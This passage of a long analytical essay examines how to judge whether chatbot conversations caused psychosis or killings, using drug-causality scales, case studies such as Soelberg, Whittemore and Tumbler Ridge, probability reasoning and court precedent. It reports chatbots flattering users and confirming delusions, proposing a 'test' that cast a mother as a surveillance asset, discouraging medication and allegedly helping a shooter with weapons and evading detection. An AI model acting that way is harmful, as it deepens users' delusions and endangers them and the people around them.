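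The World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden use a system called WHO-UMC, which doesn't assign points. Its main categories are "certain", "probable", "possible" and "unlikely", with two more for reports that lack information. Assessors ask much the same questions about timing, withdrawal and re-exposure. They can call a drug a probable cause only if other drugs or an underlying disease are unlikely to explain the event. If either could explain it, the drug is at most a possible cause.

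Both systems leave a lot to judgement. In the 1981 study, raters who had only definitions of the categories agreed poorly, scoring between 0.21 and 0.40 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). With the ten questions they reached 0.69 to 0.86. But Agbabiaka, Savović and Ernst (2008) reviewed 34 such systems in *Methods for causality assessment of adverse drug reactions* and concluded that none had won universal acceptance, because of problems with reproducibility and validity. Raters might differ, for example, on the question about other causes, because the answer is largely a matter of opinion, and changing it moves the total by three points.

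### A delusion that came back

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes the most detailed published case of new psychosis involving a chatbot. Ms A, a 26-year-old medical professional, had a history of depression, anxiety and attention-deficit disorder but had never been psychotic. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier. After 36 hours without sleep, she began using GPT-4o, partly to find out whether he had left an AI version of himself.

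The chatbot warned her that it could never replace her brother. Over a second sleepless night it also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging, and that she wasn't crazy. Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that she could communicate with him. Her delusions cleared there and doctors discharged her after seven days, but the delusions returned three months later.

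On the face of it, this is a successful withdrawal followed by a successful re-exposure. The trouble is how much else changed.

| | Before the first episode | In hospital | Before the relapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Immersive use of GPT-4o | Presumably little or none | Extensive use, now of GPT-5 |
| Sleep | Almost none for two nights | Medication available to help | Short of sleep after flying |
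| Stimulant (methylphenidate) | Taking it | Stopped | Restarted |
| Antidepressant (venlafaxine) | Taking it | Tapered | Restarted |
| Antipsychotic | None | Started | Stopped |
| Delusions | Appeared | Cleared | Returned |

Every row fits the course of her delusions about equally well. Her doctors had good reason to treat everything at once, but because they did, nobody can tell which change helped.

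Pierre and colleagues didn't use the Naranjo scale, which wasn't designed for conversations, but suppose three raters applied it to Ms A's case. A generous rater gives 2 points because the delusions followed the conversations, 1 because they cleared in hospital, 2 because they returned, and 1 because clinicians observed the psychosis, then subtracts 1 for other possible causes. The total is 5, which makes the chatbot a probable cause. A stricter rater gives no points for withdrawal or re-exposure, because so much else changed, and doesn't count a psychiatric examination as objective evidence. That leaves 1 point, which makes the chatbot a possible cause. A third rater agrees with the stricter one but notices how early Ms A was asking about a version of her brother that she was "supposed to find", and decides that the delusion started before the chatbot said anything to encourage it. That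 lowers the total to −2, which makes the chatbot a doubtful cause.

The generous rater would also have to give the stimulant 6 points, one more than the chatbot, because doctors already know that stimulants can cause psychosis. She had apparently been taking it long before she fell ill, which makes it a less likely cause, but the scale has no question about that. Under WHO-UMC, both the chatbot and the stimulant would be possible causes.

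Unlike a drug history, the chat logs show the chatbot encouraging the belief while it was forming. Pierre and colleagues conclude that it clearly played "a facilitating or mediating role" in the first episode, which seems reasonable, at least for what she came to believe. It is much less clear whether she would have become psychotic that week without the chatbot, since she had been awake for two nights on a stimulant.

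The logs also make the relapse weaker evidence that the chatbot caused her illness. Ms A found GPT-5 "much harder to manipulate", and Pierre and colleagues say the second set of delusions arose largely without its encouragement. She had gone back to using a chatbot, but it mostly did not agree with her delusions. If such agreement made her ill the first time, she should have been safer the second time. It may have mattered only in the first episode, or lack of sleep and the change in medication may have been enough both times.

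### What changes when the outcome is a killing

The questions about withdrawal, re-exposure, placebo and dose can't be answered for a killing, because it happens only once. Removing the killer's access to the chatbot doesn't undo the act, and nobody can restore that access to see whether he kills again. A blood test also can't show that he had been talking to a chatbot.

Setting aside the question about earlier reactions, a killing could score at most 6, and only if nothing else could have caused it and earlier reports had conclusively linked chatbots to killings. No such reports exist yet. If the killer was also mentally ill, the right order of events and objective proof of the act would add 3 points, and the other possible cause would subtract 1, leaving a total of 2. Almost every disputed case would be rated "possible", whether the chatbot had transformed the killer's thinking or had no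 effect on him. A company shouldn't present such a score as evidence in its favour, because the score mostly reflects tests that nobody could do.

Doctors can still apply the stronger tests to things that change before any violence. A patient can rate every few days how certain he is that his neighbour is spying on him. A watch can record his sleep, and his phone can show how often he talks to friends. These can all improve and worsen repeatedly, so a doctor could keep his medication steady, stop only the chatbot, and see whether they improve. Giving a paranoid man a flattering chatbot again would be unethical, but patients often go back to one by themselves.

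After a death, investigators can look for accidental withdrawals in the records, such as a holiday without a phone or a month on a different model. If the man's messages to his family became less suspicious during each gap and more suspicious when he returned to the chatbot, that would be good evidence that it affected his beliefs. The reason for each gap matters, though, because he may have stopped using the chatbot when he was already feeling better. And if his suspicions continued without it, the chatbot might still have started them. The Naranjo scale allows for this by giving 0, rather than a negative score, when withdrawal brings no improvement.

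Some chatbot cases include a step that doctors can measure directly. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) describes a 60-year-old man who became paranoid after false information from a chatbot led him to take sodium bromide as a salt substitute. Bromide poisoning is a long-established cause of psychosis, and a laboratory can test for it. A chatbot told another patient, aged 19, that all chemicals are poisons and encouraged him not to take his antipsychotic tablets. He improved after doctors switched him to injections, but they also taught him about his illness, limited the harm from his chatbot use and helped him rebuild contact with people. As with Ms A, it is therefore hard to tell which change helped, though doctors can at least check whether a patient is getting his medicine.

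### Reconstructing the mind of someone who has died

When the person has died, investigators can carry out a *psychological autopsy*. They interview relatives, friends and doctors, and collect medical, police and work records, to reconstruct the person's state of mind in the last weeks of life. Researchers in Los Angeles developed the method in the 1950s to help coroners decide whether unclear deaths were suicides.

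Psychological autopsy seems to work better for diagnosis than for motive. Kelly and Mann (1996), in *Validity of DSM-III-R diagnosis by psychological autopsy*, compared diagnoses made this way with those that clinicians had made while the patients were alive. Agreement on the main psychiatric disorders was high, at 0.85 on the same scale as before. There is no such check for judgements of motive, and everyone interviewed already knows the outcome.

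A judgement of cause based on documents and interviews can be badly wrong. In 1989 an explosion aboard the battleship USS Iowa killed 47 sailors, and the FBI, working from documents and interviews about one of them, concluded that he had caused it deliberately. Most of a panel of psychologists who reviewed the analysis for Congress found it unconvincing. In 1991 the Navy admitted that it had no clear proof he had caused the explosion and apologised to his family.

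### Stein-Erik Soelberg

Journalists have produced the closest thing to a published psychological autopsy of Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself in August 2025. The Wall Street Journal's *A Troubled Man, His Chatbot and a Murder-Suicide in Old Greenwich* (2025) draws on nearly 23 hours of his videos, 72 pages of police reports and interviews with people who knew him.

His troubles began years before ChatGPT existed. He divorced in 2018 and moved in with his mother, and police reports from then on describe alcoholism, suicide attempts and threats to harm himself or others. In 2019 police arrested him after a report that he was ramming parked cars, according to Greenwich Free Press' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Intensified Old Greenwich Man’s Delusions*. Even the lawyers suing for his estate say his mental health worsened in 2018.

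The onset of the delusions is harder to date. In October 2024 he posted videos comparing several chatbots. That December he told an old friend, Mike Schmitt, that he had a "connection to the divine". In *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Connecticut*, the estate's lawyers at Hagens Berman say his hundreds of hours with GPT-4o began in early 2025. If so, he held at least one grandiose belief before the conversations they blame. But he was already trying chatbots by then, so the belief may have begun after he started using them. The Journal found that his chats became increasingly delusional in May 2025.

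In the excerpts he posted, ChatGPT repeatedly agreed with him. When he asked it to search a restaurant receipt for hidden messages, it claimed to find references to his mother and to intelligence agencies. It rated his "delusion risk" near zero. After he became suspicious of a printer he shared with his mother, ChatGPT told him to disconnect the printer and watch how she reacted. She got angry, and ChatGPT described her anger as "aligned with someone protecting a surveillance asset".

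The printer exchange is probably the strongest evidence in the excerpts, because ChatGPT did more than agree with an existing suspicion. It suggested a test to get new evidence and then misread the result. Most people would be annoyed if someone unplugged their printer, so the test was almost bound to make her look guilty.

The two estates go further. His mother's estate alleges that ChatGPT "put a target" on her, according to Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* (2025), and his own alleges that it began by confirming his delusions and soon suggested new ones. A clinician could check both claims against the order of the messages. If ChatGPT was the first to describe his mother as an enemy, that idea would be hard to attribute to his illness alone. He seems to have been the source of at least one accusation, that she and a friend had tried to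 drug him through his car's air vents, and ChatGPT told him that it believed him.

Nobody outside OpenAI is known to have seen the whole log, and the mother's estate alleges that the company refused to hand it over. The public excerpts are the ones Soelberg chose to post, and he would have been unlikely to post replies that disagreed with him, because he thought he had found proof of a conspiracy. OpenAI says that ChatGPT encouraged him to contact outside professionals. The Journal found that ChatGPT had suggested contacting the emergency services, but about the supposed poisoning, so even that advice may have confirmed the delusion.

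The main rival explanation is that a worsening psychosis led him both to talk to ChatGPT for hundreds of hours and to kill his mother. His history and the alcohol make this plausible. He also had an ordinary conflict with her, since she had told friends she wanted him to move out. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT identified a delivery driver, police officers and several others as enemies too, yet he attacked the person he lived with. People with psychosis who kill most often kill relatives, so his choice of victim isn't strong evidence that ChatGPT's words led him to choose her.

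The illness and the chats may also have made each other worse, a pattern that Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, consider plausible. Soelberg had lived with his mother for about seven years before he killed her in 2025. The chats may explain what changed that year, though an illness can also get worse on its own.

It is uncertain how Soelberg would have responded to a chatbot that disagreed with him. He sometimes asked ChatGPT whether he was crazy, which suggests that he still had doubts, and a different answer might have strengthened them. But when Schmitt said he couldn't accept the divine connection, Soelberg ended the friendship. He might have dropped a sceptical chatbot too, and he already knew of others to try.

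The cause of his suicide needs to be judged separately from the cause of the killing, as a federal judge has pointed out, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. He had tried to kill himself years before he used ChatGPT, which makes it more likely that he would have died by suicide anyway. The press accounts describe no earlier attack on his mother.

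### Samuel Whittemore

If a killer survives, a psychiatrist or psychologist can carry out a *forensic psychiatric evaluation*. This involves interviewing the defendant, reading the records and speaking to people who know him, usually to advise on whether he is fit for trial and whether he was legally responsible at the time of the killing. Experts often disagree about responsibility. *How Reliable Are Forensic Evaluations of Legal Sanity?* (Gowensmith, Murrie and Boccaccini, 2013) found that in Hawaii, where courts appoint three independent evaluators, all three agreed in only 55 per cent of the cases studied.

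In February 2025, Samuel Whittemore killed his wife, Margaux, and attacked his mother at his parents' home in Readfield, Maine. That April the court committed him to a state hospital because he was not competent to stand trial (*Man accused of Readfield murder committed for mental health treatment*, 2025). By October he had recovered enough to take part in a hearing (Bangor Daily News, 2025).

A state forensic psychologist testified that the defendant had bipolar disorder and had been manic and deluded during the attack. No one had diagnosed him with a mental illness before. He had told her he was using ChatGPT as a companion for up to 14 hours a day, and that it called him smart and special. In her view, work stress and his preoccupation with AI appeared to have helped make him unstable. An expert for the defence said the defendant believed that robots were taking over the world and that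 his wife had become part machine.

Justice Michaela Murphy found him not criminally responsible and committed him to a psychiatric hospital until he is no longer dangerous, over the objections of his wife's family. The ruling depended on his state of mind during the attack, so she didn't have to decide what had made him manic. It would be wrong to cite the case as a finding that ChatGPT caused the killing.

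The psychologist's opinion carries some weight, because she worked for the state and not for anyone seeking damages from OpenAI. But her information about Whittemore's hours of use and ChatGPT's flattery came from Whittemore himself. Courts can be wary of such accounts. According to *Experimental MRIs and Lifetime Sentencing for a Juvenile*, the highest court in Massachusetts refused to let defence experts repeat what a defendant had told them about his symptoms, partly because nobody could cross-examine him about it. The chat log could confirm what ChatGPT told Whittemore and when his use increased.

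The date of that increase matters because mania can make a person talk all day and hardly sleep. If he was using ChatGPT for a few hours a day in December, and the 14-hour days began only after relatives had noticed that he wasn't sleeping, the heavy use looks more like a symptom. If the long days came first, the psychologist's account becomes more convincing. His delusions about machines don't settle the question, since Pierre and colleagues note that technological themes have become common in delusions generally. His recovery doesn't settle it either, because the hospital that treated him presumably also kept him away from ChatGPT.

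## What a chat record shows when no one states an intent

The complete logs for Soelberg and Whittemore would show when each man's use increased and who first raised each suspicion, but they might not establish whether ChatGPT contributed to the killings. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the conversations are long and full of violence, and the two sides draw opposite conclusions from them.

### A record full of violence

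OpenAI banned Jesse Van Rootselaar's first account in June 2025, after she described scenarios involving gun violence, and she later opened a second one. British Columbia's attorney general at the time said in September 2026 that OpenAI had refused to give the province her chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The magazine *Mother Jones* then described some of the conversations, citing unnamed sources.

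On 3 December a federal judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, rejected OpenAI's request to keep the material sealed, but her order released less than the first reports suggested. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), it covered the plaintiffs' amended complaints and some of their briefs, which quote the conversations. The complete logs are an exhibit to one of the complaints, and the two sides still have to negotiate how much of that exhibit to seal. So the public now has the lines the plaintiffs chose to quote, but not the rest of the conversations.

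*ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (ABC News, 2026) summarises an amended complaint that the plaintiffs filed publicly on 8 December. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT engaged with Van Rootselaar's fantasies of mass violence for more than a year, wrote a fake news story based on them, advised her about weapons and how to avoid detection, and told her that people would worship her if she killed enough victims. It also alleges that she consulted ChatGPT about school shootings on the day of the attack.

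In a motion to dismiss, which TechCrunch reported on 7 December, according to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively. OpenAI says ChatGPT turned down over 1,800 of her prompts and suggested professional help over 500 times. It also says that she disliked ChatGPT's replies after updates in autumn 2025 and wrote that she would use another AI model, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90 per cent. This defence doesn't necessarily deny what the plaintiffs say the chatbot did, as TechCrunch noted, so both sides may be quoting the same log accurately.

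### Which facts bear on cause

Much of the dispute over the Tumbler Ridge shooting is about OpenAI's duty and fault, which don't affect whether ChatGPT's words contributed to the attack. Survivors allege that OpenAI made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). The amended complaint alleges that the company did so because giving the police the shooter's logs would have exposed it to enormous liability. OpenAI replies that it doesn't have a psychotherapist's duty to warn.

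The ban is mainly evidence of what OpenAI knew and when, but it could also help with the question of cause because it marks when the conversations stopped, at least for a while. If Van Rootselaar waited several weeks before opening the second account, investigators could check whether she lost interest in violence during that gap or carried on as before.

The refusals bear on both cause and fault. A count of refusals means little without the number of requests. If she made 2,000 requests for violent material and ChatGPT refused 1,800 of them, it refused nine out of ten. If she made 10,000, it refused fewer than one in five. Even at nine out of ten, she would have received 200 answers, and someone who keeps asking may eventually get everything she wants. The 1,800 refusals could even be evidence of OpenAI's fault, because a user who is refused that often is not hard to notice.

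ChatGPT encouraged her, but it also recommended 500 times that she get help, which evidently wasn't enough to stop her. As with the reply that told Jaswant Singh Chail his purpose was to live, this failure makes it a little harder to believe that the other replies strongly influenced her. But she may have ignored the advice and enjoyed the praise.

The fall in her use of ChatGPT could be the most informative of OpenAI's figures, if the complete logs confirm it. If she kept preparing at the same pace while talking to ChatGPT a tenth as much, its replies in those last months were probably not driving her, though what she had learned or come to believe by the autumn would have stayed with her. She may also have moved to another chatbot, as she said, so her total exposure to chatbots might not have fallen. OpenAI could then argue that a stricter ChatGPT would only have sent her elsewhere sooner.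 Testing this backup-cause argument would require the other company's logs.

Another person may also have influenced Van Rootselaar. Prosecutors have charged Melody Bryant, of Washington state, with conspiring in the attack. They allege months of daily contact with Van Rootselaar, as well as money and advice on deleting messages (Johnson, 2026, *Washington resident charged with conspiracy in Canada school shooting is ordered detained*). Bryant has pleaded not guilty (WDBO, 2026, *Washington resident charged with conspiracy in Canada school shooting pleads not guilty*). If the allegations are true, Van Rootselaar had a confidant who knew about the plan and went along with it. ChatGPT's encouragement might then have added to Bryant's, or Van Rootselaar might not have needed it, and her ChatGPT logs alone can't show which.

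OpenAI mentioned more possible influences in its September motions. Weichel quotes the company as saying that the shooting involves local policing, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation and schools. OpenAI was arguing about where to hold the trial, but a jury could easily take the same list as an argument about cause. Even if the police or a clinic failed her, ChatGPT could still have contributed.

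### Why a record might contain no plan

In the opening section's invented case, a man killed his neighbour after four months of complaining about him to a chatbot. The chatbot had agreed that the noises he heard sounded deliberate and had suggested keeping a log, but neither had mentioned violence.

He may not have intended to hurt anyone during those months. Perhaps the two men met on the stairs one evening, argued, and he lost control. The conversations could still have contributed, because a man who is sure his neighbour is persecuting him will react differently to a slammed door.

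He may have had a plan and hidden it. Users can lose their accounts for violent talk, and Van Rootselaar allegedly knew that she had lost hers for that reason. As more people learn that companies ban users and report some of them to the police, more of those planning violence will presumably keep quiet about it. A chat record with no stated plan will then be weaker evidence that the user had none. Investigators could look for preparations he made during the period of the conversations, or for practical questions he asked without giving a reason.

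If the Florida State shooter hid the plan from the chatbot, that would support OpenAI's argument, reported by Law360, that the company could not have known about it. But it would be a poor reason to conclude that the chatbot's answers didn't help the shooter.

The neighbour's killer may also have formed the intention after his last conversation. In that case the chatbot can't have helped him plan the killing, but it may have given him the belief that later led him to kill. A long gap between the last conversation and the killing, say from March to September, leaves time for other events to have influenced him.

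Or he may have told someone else, or confided in a diary, an online forum or another company's chatbot. Prosecutors' allegations about Tumbler Ridge describe a person who discussed her plans with another human being for months. Someone with a willing listener has less need to tell a chatbot, and investigators who read only the chatbot logs would miss the most important conversations.

Finally, he may have stated his intention in a conversation that investigators don't have. He may have deleted it or used an account that nobody has found, and the company may not have a copy either. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025) describes how a court ordered OpenAI to preserve its chat logs during a copyright case. That continuing duty ended on 26 September 2025, after which the order covered only logs that OpenAI had already set aside.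 Unless some other rule applied, a conversation that a user deleted later that autumn could be permanently lost.

Even when the logs survive, the company usually controls the search. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) discusses an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised logs in a copyright case. It points out that if one side runs the search and supplies only the results, the other side can object that it cannot check whether they are complete or test a different theory. This objection is especially strong when nobody stated an intent. A search for violent words would find nothing in the conversations about the neighbour, and the company could truthfully report that, even though the messages about the noises might have mattered a great deal.

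### Harm without a violent word

Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a lawsuit, apparently the one brought by James Gates, about a woman in North Carolina. The suit alleges that she had delusions that her husband abused her and meant to leave her penniless in a divorce. ChatGPT allegedly strengthened those delusions, and only later produced a plan for her to kill him.

Suppose the allegations are true, and someone cut the log just before the plan. The remaining record would show an unhappy wife complaining about her husband and a chatbot taking her side, with no stated intent. What she typed later could not change how the early messages had affected her, though it does change how suspicious they look to a reader.

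This argument helps the plaintiffs less than it might seem. One-sided sympathy about a marriage must be at least as common as one-sided sympathy about a neighbour, so even if the chatbot did make this woman dangerous, the early messages alone can't show it.

### How much the absence of a plan is worth

The formula for updating odds in process tracing also works when evidence is missing. Suppose, using invented figures, that a chatbot contributed to 100 of 1,000 killings like the neighbour's, meaning that those 100 would not have happened if it had argued back. The starting probability is then 10 per cent. Suppose also that half of those 100 chat records contain no stated intent, and that 90 per cent of the other 900 contain none. The remaining 10 per cent of the 900 come from killers who mentioned their plans to a chatbot that had no influence on them.

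That gives 50 records without stated intent where the chatbot contributed and 810 where it didn't. Given such a record, the probability that the chatbot contributed is 50/860, or about 6 per cent. The absence of stated intent lowers the probability only from 10 per cent to 6.

Now suppose that users nearly always state an intent when a chatbot contributes, so that only 5 per cent of the records from those cases lack one. There would then be 5 records with no stated intent where the chatbot contributed, and the same 810 where it didn't. The probability that it contributed falls to 5/815, or about 0.6 per cent. The man's log hasn't changed, but we now have a stronger expectation that it would contain a stated intent if the chatbot had contributed. In terms of the process-tracing tests, the absence of a stated intent is a straw in the wind in the first calculation and a failed hoop test in the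 second.

How strongly we should expect a stated intent depends on what the chatbot is supposed to have done. It's difficult to get help with a plan without revealing something about it, but easy to get a chatbot to agree with a belief about a neighbour without mentioning a plan. Suppose a chatbot contributed to 100 killings, by helping with a plan in 40 and strengthening a belief in 60. If 5 per cent of the records in the planning group and 80 per cent of those in the belief group contain no stated intent, the overall figure is 50 per cent.

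| What the chatbot did | Killings | Records without stated intent | Probability before seeing the record | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped with a plan | 40 | 2 | 4% | 0.2% |
| Strengthened a belief | 60 | 48 | 6% | 5.6% |
| Did not contribute | 900 | 810 | 90% | 94.2% |
| Total | 1,000 | 860 | 100% | 100% |

If a chat record contains no stated intent, it is very unlikely that the chatbot helped with a plan, but the probability that it strengthened a belief barely changes. A company that points out that the man never mentioned violence therefore has a good defense against the allegation that its chatbot helped him plan, but it has hardly answered the allegation that the chatbot strengthened his belief.

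Gaps in the record matter just as much. In the earlier calculation, only 5 per cent of the records where the chatbot contributed contained no stated intent. If investigators have recovered only half of the man's conversations, and users who state an intent do so only once, half of those statements will be in the missing conversations. Investigators would then find no stated intent in 52.5 per cent of the cases where the chatbot contributed and in 95 per cent of those where it didn't. The probability that it contributed would be 5.8 per cent instead of 0.6 per cent, so losing half the log removes most of the evidential value of finding no stated intent. A company that relies on the absence of a plan should have to show that the log is complete.

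The starting probability matters too. If other evidence had already made it as likely as not that the chatbot contributed, the figures of 50 and 90 per cent would lower the probability only to 36 per cent. Good evidence found afterwards can also outweigh the absence of a plan. Suppose the man told his sister something false about the neighbour that he could only have got from the chatbot, and that he was ten times as likely to say it if the chatbot contributed as if it didn't. That would raise the 6 per cent to 38 per cent, but the 0.6 per cent only to about 6 per cent.

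This reasoning is limited because nobody knows the real percentages. A company could estimate some of them by checking what share of users later convicted of a violent crime had mentioned it in their chats. It would be harder to identify the users its chatbot had influenced, because that is the question in dispute. An expert should therefore give a range of figures and explain what would have to be true for each.

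### What else to look for

When nobody states an intent, investigators have to work from the rest of the chat record and from the person's life outside it. It is often most useful to establish who introduced an idea. If a man wrote only that he heard noises at night, and the chatbot was the first to suggest that his neighbour was making them on purpose, the chatbot did more than agree with him. But if he had told his sister a year earlier that he suspected the neighbour, the idea didn't originate with the chatbot. The order of messages within one conversation can mislead because some chatbots draw on a user's earlier conversations, so a suspicion that the chatbot seems to raise in May may be one that the man typed in February.

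A man who follows the suggestion to keep a log of the noises will soon have pages of them, and to him they will look like proof. The printer test that ChatGPT proposed to Soelberg is similar in that respect. The suggestion sounds harmless, and it might be good advice for a dispute with a landlord.

Changes over several weeks are more informative than any single line. Raters who don't know that the man killed anyone could read his messages in date order and score how certain he was each week that his neighbour was persecuting him. A better test would mix his log with nine others from people who complained just as much about a neighbour and hurt nobody, and ask each rater to pick out the killer's. Someone guessing would be right one time in ten. If the raters did no better than that, people who now see menace in his messages probably see it because they know what he did. If they did much better,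 that would show that he was visibly becoming dangerous, though not that the chatbot was the reason.

As with Whittemore, his hours of use mainly help establish whether the heavy use came before or after his beliefs changed. They are a crude measure of influence, because one memorable reply could affect him more than a week of small talk.

Investigators should also search his devices, email and bank statements for other accounts and services. Suppose he asked three chatbots the same question about the noises, two suggested the plumbing, and he went back only to the one that blamed the neighbour. He would then have chosen that chatbot because it agreed with what he already believed, at least at first. It could still have strengthened his belief, and it would help to know whether he would have given up if all three had mentioned the plumbing.

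A user's behaviour offline connects the chatbot's words to the act. Many people read a reply and forget it. If a man bought a notebook the day after the chatbot suggested keeping a log, filled it with times and dates, and showed it to the police as proof, the reply clearly affected what he did. If he never kept a log and never mentioned the chatbot to anyone, the replies may have meant little to him. A friend might also remember that he stopped visiting around the time the conversations became longer, though such memories tend to become more definite after a killing.

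### Replaying the conversation

Giving the same messages to a different chatbot doesn't prove that a better product would have saved the neighbour, even if the other chatbot challenges the man's suspicions where the original agreed with them.

The simplest version is to feed the man's recorded messages to the new model one at a time. This fails almost at once, because his later messages were replies to the original chatbot. Suppose the new model first replies that the noises are probably the pipes. The man's next recorded message is "I knew you'd see it too", which he wrote after the original chatbot agreed with him. He would never have written that to a chatbot that had just disagreed.

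A sounder version keeps the original conversation up to a chosen point and asks the new model for only the next reply. Models can answer the same message differently each time, so the researchers should repeat this perhaps a hundred times and report how often each kind of reply appears. They should also test the original model the same way. If it rarely produces anything like the recorded reply, either that reply was a fluke or the researchers haven't recreated the conditions, for example because they lack the hidden instructions or saved memories that the real chatbot used. The conversation up to that point also contains weeks of agreement, and a new model may continue in that tone even though it would never have started that way.

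Researchers could also use a language model to simulate the man, so that both sides of the conversation can change. Aquilina and colleagues used invented characters in this way to compare chatbots. This is a reasonable way to study how chatbots behave with a certain type of user. But it can't show how this man would have reacted, because the simulated replies are only a language model's predictions.

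All these versions can at best show what another model would have written. The probability that switching models would have prevented the killing is the probability that the replies would have differed in a way that mattered, multiplied by the probability that such replies would have stopped the man. Suppose the new model challenges him in 80 replays out of 100. If a challenge had a 5 per cent chance of stopping him, the switch had a 4 per cent chance of preventing the killing; if a challenge had a 50 per cent chance, the switch had a 40 per cent chance. A thousand more replays would make the 80 per cent more precise but wouldn't help estimate how likely a challenge was to stop him.

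Replaying a chat with another model can refute a claim more easily than it can support one. If the other model consistently gives practically the same replies as the original, the man would have read much the same words had he used it, and there is no reason to think he would have acted differently. That would refute the claim that he would not have killed if he had used that model, but not the claim that he would not have killed if he had used no chatbot, or one that argued back.

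Replays can also show how often a model gives a particular reply, which is one of the numbers needed for a likelihood ratio. They may also help show whether an idea came from the model or the user. If the original model suggests that the neighbour is malicious in 90 of 100 replays of a message that mentions only noises, the idea probably came from the model. For questions of fault, replaying the messages with a different model can show that a more careful product was possible, provided that model existed at the time. Testers should choose the model and the messages in advance, because otherwise they could try ten models and report only the one that suits their side.

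The best evidence for the number that a replay can't supply is how the man reacted when his own chatbot disagreed with him. Most long records probably contain a few such moments. OpenAI says that Van Rootselaar responded to replies she didn't like by announcing that she would use another model. Suppose that in the second month the chatbot told the neighbour's killer that old buildings make noises at night, and he dropped the subject for ten days. That would be some reason to think more such replies could have helped. If he instead answered that the neighbour must have turned the chatbot against him too, he might have seen a more sceptical model as just another enemy.

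## What courts ask before they call speech a cause

In an American civil court, a family suing over a killing must show that the chatbot more likely than not contributed to it. If an expert studies the chat log and estimates a 40 per cent chance that it did, a scientist could publish that figure, but the family would lose the case. At 60 per cent, the family could recover all its damages, even though there is a 40 per cent chance that the chatbot made no difference.

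Courts also ask questions about cause that scientists don't, and they often dismiss lawsuits over speech before anyone has examined the evidence of cause.

### The legal steps

The concept of general causation comes from suits over drugs and chemicals, such as the Lipitor cases. The judge decides whether an expert's method is reliable enough for a jury to hear. If it isn't, the plaintiff may lose, but the judge hasn't found that the exposure is harmless. A plaintiff doesn't need a study to show that people sometimes follow instructions, but a company could reasonably demand evidence for the less obvious claim that months of agreement from a chatbot can make a deluded man violent.

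To establish specific causation, experts often list the possible causes and rule out the alternatives, or rely on evidence that the suspected cause doubled the risk. Ruling out alternatives works badly when another cause, such as psychosis, is plainly present and may have acted together with the chatbot.

Lawyers call the next step *cause in fact*. The usual test is but-for causation, though some courts ask instead whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, partly to deal with cases like the two merging fires. Florida's standard jury instructions combine the two tests, requiring that carelessness contribute substantially to an injury that would not have happened without it. This is the legal step closest to the scientific question. But "substantial" has no numerical threshold, so two juries could agree on every fact and still reach different answers.

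*Proximate cause* limits responsibility. A court can accept that something made a difference and still decide that the harm was too remote or too hard to foresee. A chatbot that gave a killer correct bus times would not be a proximate cause of the killing, even if he could not have reached his victim without them.

A deliberate crime by someone else often ends the defendant's liability at this step, and lawyers then call the crime a *superseding cause*. The main exception is a crime that the defendant should have guarded against. A landlord who ignores a broken lock after three burglaries may be liable for the fourth, although the burglar acted freely. So whether Owen's decision to kill Reed ends a chatbot company's liability may depend on what the company could have foreseen, which is a separate question from whether the chatbot influenced him.

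### Songs, a magazine, video games and a murder manual

In *Waller v. Osbourne* (1991), parents blamed their son's suicide on an Ozzy Osbourne song that they said contained a subliminal message. A federal judge found no such message and ruled that the First Amendment protected the song because it wasn't incitement. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), speech is incitement only if the speaker intends it to produce immediate lawless action and it is likely to do so. Because the song was protected, the judge didn't have to decide whether the boy would have lived if he had never heard it.

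The plaintiffs in *Herceg v. Hustler* (1987) got further. A 14-year-old had died accidentally while trying a dangerous practice described in a *Hustler* article that included warnings not to attempt it. A jury awarded damages, but an appeals court reversed the verdict, again on free speech grounds, because the article wasn't incitement.

In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), the parents of three students killed by a 14-year-old classmate in Kentucky sued the makers of video games, a film and websites he had used. The appeals court upheld the dismissal, mainly because it found that the companies could not have foreseen the shooting. It reasoned that millions of people play such games and hardly any of them shoot anyone. The court added that the boy's deliberate violence would be a superseding cause in any case.

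The court's point about millions of players is a good argument about foreseeability but a poor one about cause. An effect can be rare and still be real, which is why the rarity of myocarditis didn't rule out the vaccine as its cause. The case ended before trial, so nobody tested whether the games had influenced the boy.

In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), a contract killer had followed a manual for hired murderers, and his victims' relatives sued its publisher. The publisher agreed, for the purposes of its motion, that it had meant to help criminals and had helped this one, but argued that free speech protected it anyway. The appeals court disagreed and let the case proceed towards trial. The publisher settled in 1999, before a jury could consider how much difference the book had made.

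A man who already had a client and a fee might well have killed without a manual. Providing the manual could still count as aiding and abetting, which requires knowingly giving substantial help, because help can be substantial even if the crime would have happened without it.

The fullest finding on cause is in *Commonwealth v. Carter*, a Massachusetts criminal case. Michelle Carter, aged 17, had spent weeks urging her boyfriend, Conrad Roy, to kill himself. In 2017 a judge sitting without a jury convicted her of involuntary manslaughter because she had told Roy by phone to go back after he broke off his suicide attempt. The judge reasoned that Roy's decision to stop had cut the link between her earlier messages and his death, and that her instruction had created a new one.

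This resembles process tracing, because the judge looked for a moment when Roy's behaviour changed and asked what she had said to him next. The evidence was weak because nobody had recorded the call, and the main proof of what she said was a message she sent to a friend two months later. A chat log would be much better evidence of the words. The state's highest court upheld the conviction in 2019, rejecting her free-speech defence and accepting that her pressure had overcome Roy's will.

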